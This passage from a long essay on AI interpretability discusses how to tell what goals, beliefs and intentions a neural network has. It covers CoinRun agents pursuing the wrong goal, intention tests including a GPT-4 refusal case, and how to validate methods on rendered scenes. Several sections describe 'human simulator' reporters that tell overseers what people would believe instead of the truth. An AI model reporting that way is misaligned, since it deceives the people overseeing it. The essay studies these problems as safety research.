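The simulator records every position, move and reward in training, and these are identical for the two agents. In the experiments that Ward and colleagues discuss, agents trained on the standard levels ignored the coin when researchers moved it. Anyone who had labelled their goal "coin" because the reward was for collecting it would have been wrong. Agents trained with the coin in many different places did collect it.

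Moving the coin can't always show what a network's goal is. One network could always head for the right end of the level. Another could first check where the coin is, then head for the coin if it is at the right end and for the right end if it isn't. The two would make the same moves in every possible level, so whether they have the same goal depends on what counts as a goal.

### Behaviour or internal states

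Taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will act to satisfy those desires. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises his position as the claim that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. On this view, the relevant evidence is behaviour, including behaviour in unusual levels. Someone who holds it might still study the activations, but only to make better predictions.

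The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the opposing view, that beliefs and desires are specific internal states. To believe that a door is locked is to be in a state that means "the door is locked" and has the effects a belief should have. The network that checks for the coin has a state that the other network lacks, so the two might differ in what they believe or want even though they always move alike, and one would have to look inside them to find out.

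In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis proposed that an interpreter should work from all the physical facts about a person, not just their behaviour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) adapts this idea to neural networks, where the evidence would include the weights, activations, inputs, outputs, training history and facts about the environment.

This evidence is useful only with a theory of what gives an internal state its meaning. Chalmers describes two common principles, on which a state represents cats if it reliably correlates with cats (information) or if it drives behaviour directed at cats (use). A probe tests for information and an edit tests for use, so the experiments on Othello and Rayworld gave some evidence under both. But correlation works better for things one can perceive than for concepts like democracy, and a state's use often fits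 several meanings equally well.

Chalmers wants interpretability to identify propositional attitudes, which consist of a proposition and an attitude towards it. For example, a system might believe the proposition "there has been an earthquake", want it to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Finding that the concept "earthquake" is active doesn't distinguish these cases. As a long-term aim, he proposes a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a judgement, held with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win.

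Existing methods can't produce such a log. In one of Chalmers's examples, an edit makes a language model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advises people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it doesn't continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A log entry that the model believes the tower is in Rome would predict the travel advice but not this failure, and an entry that it doesn't believe this would predict the failure but not the advice. Probes also require someone to choose each proposition in advance. Chalmers accepts that "belief" and "desire" may need to give way to more precise categories, and says that nobody yet has anything close to a complete theory of how internal states get their content.

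### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues quantify Dennett's idea. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row with cheese at one end, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Let the cheese be worth +1 and missing it −1. A goal by itself doesn't specify how competently the mouse will pursue it. The researchers therefore consider every average reward the mouse could achieve, and for each one take the most random behaviour that achieves it. This gives a family of predictions,

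*P*(towards the cheese) = *e*<sup>*β*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*β*</sup> + *e*<sup>−*β*</sup>),

where *β* stands for competence. The best prediction for this mouse has *β* = ln 2, which gives 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely it is that the result was an accident.

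If the goal is unknown, a researcher can test many candidate goals and keep the highest score. The result then depends on which variables the goals may mention. For example, a mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for goals about cheese but 0.69 for the goal of going left. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system without randomness gets the maximum score for goals about its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little.

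Their grid-world experiment shows a less obvious problem. They enlarged the target area from one square to four and calculated the best behavior for each size. As the area grew, the score for the actual reward fell because more ways of behaving did well under it, but the highest score across all goals stayed high. The best route leads to the nearest target squares, so a goal that includes only those squares predicts the route better than the actual reward does. On Dennett's view, the narrower goal may be the better description of the agent. Someone who thinks goals are internal states would call that description a mistake if the agent works out its route from the full reward.

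In the corridor, "coin" and "right end" get the same score on the training levels, and only new levels could distinguish them. The measure also requires running different behaviours in the system's environment, so recordings aren't enough. This is easy in a grid world, but nobody can swap in a different assistant and rerun a month of a company's correspondence.

### What an agent would stop doing

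Ward and colleagues define intention in terms of the outcomes that gave an agent its reason to act. Under their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays 100 and the garage is worth 60, so the fire leaves him 40 better off. If he could have the payment without the fire, doing nothing would gain him 100, which is more than 40, so he intended to get the payment. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would gain him 0, which is less than 40, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew it would happen. When an agent has several reasons, the definition uses a set of outcomes that together make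 the alternative as good, but wouldn't if any were left out.

This calculation uses Bob's own values and beliefs. For systems whose values are unknown, the researchers propose a behavioural test in which they guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent does something else. They prove that the test agrees with the definition if the agent behaves optimally after every possible change and departs from its usual behaviour only when it gains from it. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the CoinRun agent trained on standard levels, it still went to the right end, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason for going there. In the same test, the agent trained on varied levels no longer went to the end.

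The test gives a strange result for GPT-4, which translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the researchers added "I already know how to make C-4" to the request. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, or that the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The added sentence both named C-4 and claimed that the user already knew how to make it. If GPT-4 also refused when given a sentence that named C-4 without claiming any knowledge, then the claim of knowledge was probably not what changed its behaviour.

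The test is also very permissive, since it may ascribe intentions to anything that adapts. If someone warms a room with a fire, the thermostat switches off the heating, so by this test it intended to warm the room. Chalmers might not object, because he thinks a thermostat can have a goal in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind.

Intention also depends on belief. In another of the paper's examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but didn't intend to cause it in that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Judging whether an AI system intended something may therefore require knowing how it represented the situation.

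### Four requirements for a belief

One way to find out what people believe is to offer them bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that a language model can't collect its winnings, and that its behaviour consists mostly of text. (The second point applies less to models that carry out long tasks as agents.) On the other hand, researchers can read and change every activation. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, and propose that it counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements:

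- **Accuracy.** What a probe reads from the representation is mostly correct on questions where the researchers know the answer and would expect the model to know it.
- **Coherence.** The readings roughly obey logic and probability, and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the representation works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
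- **Use.** The model relies on the representation to decide what to write. Suppose an edit marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain. That would be evidence of use.

No single requirement is enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had been over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. Other researchers found different directions for truth in positive and negative statements about cities, which is also some evidence against uniformity.

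The four requirements work badly for the questions people most want to ask. A test of accuracy needs settled facts, so it can't include "humans have free will" or a disputed claim about economics. On settled facts, a true claim is usually also one that most educated people accept. Representing what these people accept would help a language model predict their writing, which it was trained to do. That representation would be accurate on the test, largely coherent and useful in many subjects, and the model would rely on it. It could therefore meet all four requirements to a high degree and still be a human simulator. It would differ from a representation of truth only where most people are wrong or undecided, and nobody could grade the answers in those cases.

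A model whose training texts all describe whales as fish might reasonably represent whales as fish, but it would score lower on accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones. They decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test, though they allow that this requirement might suit models trained on specially selected texts.

### Labels for values

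Suppose a renderer draws a film in which the owner of the diamond sells it to pay for a neighbour's operation. The program can record the price and whether the neighbour recovered, but it has no entry for whether the owner did the right thing unless somebody supplies one. If 70 of 100 viewers approve, a label of "right" or "70% right" records their judgement. Ten years later, after more thought, 85 of the same 100 might approve.

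Viewers can also change their minds about whether the diamond is in the vault, but the program's record shows when they were mistaken, and there is no such record for the sale. Even someone who believes in moral facts has no instrument for measuring them. A network that matches the viewers' labels perfectly is a good predictor of those viewers at that time. On questions of fact, experimenters can expose a human simulator with films that deceive people. They have no equivalent films for the sale, because they would already need to know which judgements about it were mistaken.

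Christiano and colleagues deal with this by first seeking a reporter that answers questions about objective facts, such as whether the camera shows what is really happening, instead of what an AI system is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". They call this narrow elicitation. It also avoids some disputes about words. If somebody swaps a chair for an identical-looking one, the reporter doesn't have to define "the same chair", but it must not answer that the chair has simply been standing there.

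They also claim that answers to narrow questions "may be sufficient" to define an acceptable utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, even for a very powerful AI system. Their rough proposal works like this:

1. A person asks factual questions about possible versions of herself a day from now, such as whether each has eaten and is unhurt. She picks the one she would most trust to make the next choice. She can also pick somebody else.
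2. The AI system predicts whom that person would pick in turn, after asking similar questions.
3. After many such steps, the system chooses the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

The system mainly has to keep people safe and keep their options open while they work out what they want, so nobody has to judge the distant future today. The proposal assumes that the system can do this, that waiting is acceptable, and that both the people and the system reason fairly well.

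Small errors could build up along the chain. If each of 365 daily choices had an independent 1% chance of going irreversibly wrong, the chance of a year without such an error would be 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this kind of risk, since their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow.

That reply is less convincing if somebody is trying to influence the chain. In their example, a brilliant marketer shows a woman a ten-second advertisement, and five years later the woman devotes her life to making paperclips. Answers to narrow questions would show that she was fed and unharmed throughout, but not whether the marketer planned the change or it happened by chance. They suggest comparing her with versions of herself who saw other advertisements. If nearly all of those versions care little about paperclips, the system should give little weight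 to the one who loves them. They say this idea needs much more work.

### Cheap truth and stretched concepts

There are also reasons to doubt that narrow questions have answers a reporter could learn from people's labels, and one comes from logic. A logician interprets a language by assigning objects or sets of objects to its words, and a sentence is true under that interpretation if the objects fit it. This kind of truth is easy to achieve, because Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes all of them true.

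Suppose a predictor has four possible states, A, B, C and D. Viewers answer "safe" for A and B and "stolen" for C and D, but they are wrong about B, where a printed screen has fooled them. If a reporter defined "safe" as "in state A or B", all the viewers' answers would be true under that definition. The reporter would translate the predictor's states faithfully but give "safe" the wrong meaning. The flexible alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues relied on the same freedom in assigning meanings to states.

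Asking more questions and penalizing complexity would remove many arbitrary dictionaries, but might not remove the one that defines "safe" as "a state in which viewers would answer 'safe'". A reporter that used this dictionary would be a human simulator. One possible remedy is to train the reporter on experts' explanations of parts of the predictor, and to follow how those parts developed during training. That would make the reporter use the predictor's structure, but the reporter would also learn any mistakes the experts regularly make.

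Another doubt concerns extending a concept from easy cases to strange ones. Suppose a method starts from correct human answers and always produces a reporter whose "yes" answers are all correct and which settles at least one new case. One could add the new answers to the labels and run the method again, apparently extending the concept each time, but repetition can't add information the original labels lacked.

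A question that looks purely factual can depend on what someone values. Suppose two people each keep a diamond ring in a vault, one as an investment and the other because it belonged to her late husband. A thief replaces each ring with an atom-for-atom copy. If asked whether the ring is safe, the investor might accept "yes" as the answer, but the widow would not. They would give the same answers about ordinary thefts, so no method could learn from those answers alone how to treat the copies.

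Narrow elicitation may still be possible. The reporter could answer "unclear" about the copies, and a planning system could choose only plans under which the original ring clearly stays in place. Or the reporter could say that somebody had swapped the ring, as Christiano and colleagues want it to do for the chair, and let the owner decide whether that matters. But it would still have to recognise which changes to mention. Neither owner wants a warning every time a speck of dust lands on the ring, so the reporter would need some idea of what they care about.

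### Checks without a reference answer

Researchers can still check whether an interpretation is coherent, but a probe can give coherent answers about the wrong thing. For example, a probe meant to detect a model's beliefs might instead detect whether a sentence is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories. It would accept that Holmes lives in Baker Street, reject the negation and answer consistently when the sentences were rephrased. A coherence check would miss this mistake because it detects only contradictions.

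Predicting new behaviour is a more demanding test. In the corridor, "it pursues the right end" could correctly predict behaviour in a thousand new levels with the coin in different places, but "it walks right until it reaches a wall" might do equally well. A level with a wall halfway along and a way round it would distinguish the two explanations, but a researcher would build that level only if she had thought of the second one.

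She could also edit the activations that supposedly hold the goal, changing it from the right end to the left. If the agent turns round, the edit may have changed its goal, or it may only have changed the command "step right" to "step left". Putting a pit on the left would help tell these apart, because an agent with a new goal should try to jump over the pit, while one with only a new command might walk into it. As with the supposed carry variable in Llama, an edit can have exactly the predicted effect even when the model hardly needs the edited activations.

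Agreement between methods is good evidence if the methods are likely to make different mistakes. Nearly all of Canavan and colleagues' methods wrongly identified political leaning as accuracy, so their agreement would have been misleading. In the corridor, watching the agent, training a probe to detect its target and fitting a goal to its moves could all lead to the answer "coin" if done only on the standard levels. Moving the coin once would be more informative than adding a fourth method.

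## How much should a success on rendered scenes count?

A researcher who can't check her method's answers in the setting she cares about can first try it on rendered scenes, where she knows the answers. How much more confidence a success gives her depends on how often a method that doesn't work would have succeeded too.

Gamella and colleagues make a related argument about the light tunnel. They argue that a general method for recovering causal factors should work on a system this simple, so one that fails there will probably fail on harder problems. A method that succeeds might still fail on those problems, so they conclude that "only a negative result is truly informative".

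The argument assumes that the tunnel is easier than the real applications in every respect that matters, and that a failure is the method's fault. Gamella and colleagues tried to ensure the second by searching widely for good settings and asking the designers of two of the methods for help. But they couldn't rule out that two of the three failures came from the choice of architecture or from too little data.

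### Failures caused by the images

With rendered scenes, a failure can also come from images that look unlike anything the network was trained on. *3DB* (2021) describes a tool that uses rendered scenes to find image classifiers' mistakes. A classifier trained on photographs did worse on a rendered coffee mug when its inside was visible. The researchers suspected this was because the mug was empty, whereas mugs in the training photographs usually had coffee in them. When they filled it with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, the classifier gave the same answer for every mixture from only 20.7% of viewpoints. An empty mug on a real table might cause the same mistake, so the renderer doesn't seem to have caused this failure.

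To find out how many failures carry over from renders to photographs, the researchers made a 3D model of a room and placed scanned objects in it. For each object, they picked five rendered scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, then recreated and photographed all ten in the actual room. The classifier was right on both versions or wrong on both in 85% of cases. If its results on the two versions had been unrelated, the agreement would have been about 50%, because half of the chosen renders were successes. The agreement was less reliable for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill.

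This is fairly good evidence that most failures on careful renders are real. But the researchers had adjusted the objects' surfaces by hand to make them more realistic, and they were studying a classifier's mistakes. A probe might fail on renders that the classifier handles well. So it helps to render the same scenes in several styles, as Wang and colleagues did, and see whether the failure persists. It also helps to check that the network can do its own task on the renders, because if it can't, a failed probe is weak evidence against the probing method.

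### Passes and failures in numbers

Call a method sound if its interpretations would also be right in the setting where researchers want to use it. Suppose that sound methods pass a test with probability *s* and unsound ones with probability *u*. For someone who starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

confidence after a pass = *s* / (*s* + *u*),

confidence after a failure = (1 − *s*) / ((1 − *s*) + (1 − *u*)).

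The pass rates in this table are only illustrative:

| Test | Sound methods pass | Unsound methods pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Strict | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Odd-looking renders | 50% | 40% | 56% | 45% |
| Hard for every method | 40% | 20% | 67% | 43% |

The easy test behaves as Gamella and colleagues describe. A pass hardly changes the researcher's confidence, while a failure halves it. But a failure shifts the odds more than a pass only when the pass rates for sound and unsound methods add up to more than 100%. If odd-looking renders make sound methods fail half the time, a failure is only weak evidence that a method is unsound.

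The strict test makes both results more informative because it rejects unsound methods without rejecting sound ones. Making a test harder isn't enough to achieve this, as the last row shows.

Even odds may also be too high a starting point for a new method. Someone who starts with 10% confidence in the method should have only 12.5% after it passes the easy test, and 33% after it passes the strict one.

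### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed the idea behind the strict test into a general account of evidence. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) argues that data support a claim only if they agree with it and the claim probably wouldn't have passed the test so well if it were false. An unsound method has a 30% chance of failing the easy test and an 80% chance of failing the strict one, so only the strict test is at all severe.

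Her book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) describes clinical trials that Duke University ran between 2007 and 2010, using a model that was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would suit each patient. A student had complained that the model's developers removed over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted the model best. When researchers elsewhere kept the training and test data apart, the model's predictions were no better than chance. Tests on samples chosen to fit the model were very unlikely to reveal that failure.

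Mayo criticises the Bayes factor, a common Bayesian test that compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, partly because it ignores how researchers selected the result. Suppose a researcher tries an unsound method with ten settings and reports only the best. If each setting has an independent 20% chance of passing the strict test, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A sound method is almost certain to pass at least once, so a reported pass should raise confidence only to 53%. Readers can allow for this with Bayes' rule, but only if they know about all ten attempts.

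Her other objection is that the two hypotheses may leave out other possibilities. One white swan strongly supports "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it hardly tests whether the figure is 90%. The calculation above covers every method, since each is either sound or unsound, but *u* is an average over many ways of being unsound. A test that rejects 80% of the faulty methods researchers have tried might still pass every human simulator.

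### From rendered scenes to other settings

A method can pass a severe test on rendered scenes and still fail elsewhere. This is a question of external validity, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives its usual definition: whether a finding holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar problem with using experiments on small AI models to predict how large ones will behave. They point out that experiments on small models alone can't establish that the predictions hold, which requires further experiments at a larger scale. Similarly, tests on rendered scenes alone can't establish that a method works on photographs, however many scenes they include.

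König and colleagues distinguish external validity from construct validity, which is whether an experiment measures what the researcher wants to know. If a probe reads distance from renders but not from photographs, the problem is external validity. Testing on photographs wouldn't help if the probe reads a scripted character's "goal" variable and the researcher wants to know the network's own goal, because that is a problem of construct validity.

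How much a success counts also depends on how broad the claim is. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, distinguishes claims about a particular trained model from claims about a learning algorithm. A successful edit in one network supports a claim about that network, but to claim that the method finds the variables that networks use, a researcher would need to test it on several networks trained in different ways.

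Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing the conditions it needs, collecting evidence for and against each condition, and narrowing the conclusion to fit the evidence. They apply this to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When other researchers rebuilt the collection in the same way, image classifiers scored about 11% to 14% lower on the new version, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores are therefore a better guide to which classifier is best than to how accurate it will be.

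There is evidence against relying on rendered scenes even to rank interpretability methods. The settings that Locatello and colleagues chose on one image collection did only a little better than chance on another.

### Making a test stricter

Many unsound methods pass tests on rendered scenes because the renderer supplies something they won't have later. A researcher can make the test stricter by taking these things away:

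1. List everything the method took from the renderer, including anything she used to choose settings.
2. Withhold the items one at a time, replacing each with something that would be available without a renderer. The main items are the list of variables, the labels, the counterfactual images and the independent sampling of the variables. Then withhold them all.
3. Fix the settings and the pass mark before looking at any results.
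4. Run the same test on some methods that she knows to be faulty and some that she knows to work.
5. Compare the results with the renderer's record once, at the end.

It's easy to leave something off the list in the first step. In the light-tunnel tests, for example, Gamella and colleagues specified which factors the multiview method's kinds of measurement shared, instead of having the method learn this. They were following the method's original experiments, but someone studying an unfamiliar system wouldn't know which factors were shared.

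*CIDER-FM* (2026) gives an example of the third step. The researchers wanted to estimate how the red level of the tunnel's lamp affects one of the tunnel's light sensors. They used the tunnel's simulator to compare seven combinations of observational and experimental data, chose one, and kept it for the real measurements. But the reported case comes from an exploratory study, so they may have chosen the case itself after seeing other results.

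The fourth step estimates *s* and *u*. Sarkar did part of this by planting two faults in an image classifier. In its training images, an object's horizontal position revealed its shape, and only a few of the forty possible orientations appeared. For each factor, his audit computes *F*, the variation in the classifier's error between different values of the factor divided by the variation within each value. The audit detected both faults, with *F* = 2.1 for horizontal position and 45.9 for orientation.

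The classifier's error also depended significantly on size (5.8) and vertical position (1.5), which Sarkar had not tampered with. Under the paper's rule, these should have counted as faults too, but its results don't list them. Someone who didn't know which faults Sarkar had planted might have reported four faults. So it is better if the person judging the results doesn't know which methods are faulty.

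### A study of distance

Suppose a network predicts the next frame of rendered films in which a box slides across a warehouse floor. A researcher reports that the network represents the box's distance from the camera. She trained a linear probe on each of twelve layers using 10,000 labelled frames and kept the best layer, where *R*² was 0.95. She wants to use the same method on a network trained on footage of a real warehouse, where nobody has measured the distances. These figures are invented.

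Her list of what the renderer supplied starts with the variable "distance" and its true values, which she used to train the probes and to choose the layer. The renderer also supplied redrawn frames, which she used to choose the size of the edit she made to the network through the probe. Finally, it varied each box's size and brightness independently of its distance.

She then decides that the test edit will move the box from 4 metres away to 2, and that the recipe will pass if its Edit Fidelity is at least 0.25, one of the thresholds Brodjian and colleagues used. A colleague renders 1,000 new films, some showing unusually small boxes or boxes on platforms, and keeps their records from her. In each run, she will choose the layer using only the labels allowed in that run.

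| Withheld | Replacement | Edit Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.62 |
| Variable list | Five quantities suggested by people who watched the films, of which she keeps the one whose removal most harms the network's predictions | 0.51 |
| Labels | People's estimates of distance from single frames | 0.12 |
| Redrawn frames | An edit that moves the probe's reading exactly to 2 metres | 0.57 |
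| Independent sampling | Films in which distant boxes are usually dim | 0.38 |
| All four | All of these | 0.04 |

The recipe still works without any one of the other items, but it fails without the true labels. People thought small boxes were farther away than they were, and the probe learned to make the same mistake. To check this, she trained the probe on true distances with random errors as large as people's, and the fidelity was 0.55. So the pattern in people's mistakes caused the failure much more than their size did.

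She also tests twenty faulty versions of the recipe. Each reads something other than distance, such as the box's height in the picture, and converts it to metres. In the original films every box stood on the floor, so height predicted distance well, and fourteen of the twenty would have passed a test that required an *R*² of at least 0.9. Only four pass the new test. For comparison, she trains twenty networks to store distance in known activations and gives the recipe their locations. Eighteen pass each test.

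These are the pass rates of the easy and strict tests in the earlier table. Starting from even odds, her original result should have made her 56% confident that the recipe would work in the actual warehouse. After the new failure, her confidence should be about 11%. Her study still supports the narrower claim that a linear probe trained on true distances finds a direction this network uses to place the box.

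Withholding one item at a time can miss the effects of combinations. For example, people's estimates might do more harm when distant boxes are also dim. She could instead use a fractional design like Sarkar's, with eight tests: one that withholds nothing, six that each withhold a different pair of items, and one that withholds all four. Each item is then missing from half of the tests, and the difference in average results between the two halves estimates the item's average effect.

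If she revises the recipe, she needs new films, because she now knows what the first set contains. She should also repeat the whole test, since fixing one fault can create another. When Sarkar trained his classifier to ignore horizontal position, *F* for size rose from 5.8 to 26.3.

### Four kinds of success

The same questions apply to published successes. This table gives what each kind typically takes from the renderer and the most it supports without one:

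| Success | What it used from the renderer | What it supports without a renderer |
|---|---|---|
| A labelled probe reads a variable | The variable and its true values, and often independent sampling | Someone with correct labels may be able to read a similar variable, whether or not the network uses it |
| An edit through a probe produces the scene the renderer would have drawn | The variable, its true values and the correct altered output | Similar edits are worth trying where people can supply good labels, but they would need another way to judge the output |
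| An unsupervised method recovers the renderer's variables | The list and true values for scoring, and often independent sampling or help in choosing the best network | The method may recover variables elsewhere if its assumptions hold there and its settings didn't depend on the true values |
| A reporter trained on a limited viewer's labels is right where the viewer is wrong | The question, the scenes that deceive the viewer, and the true answers for scoring only | Training can produce a reporter that avoids its labellers' mistakes, at least for mistakes of that kind and concepts that are as easy to translate |
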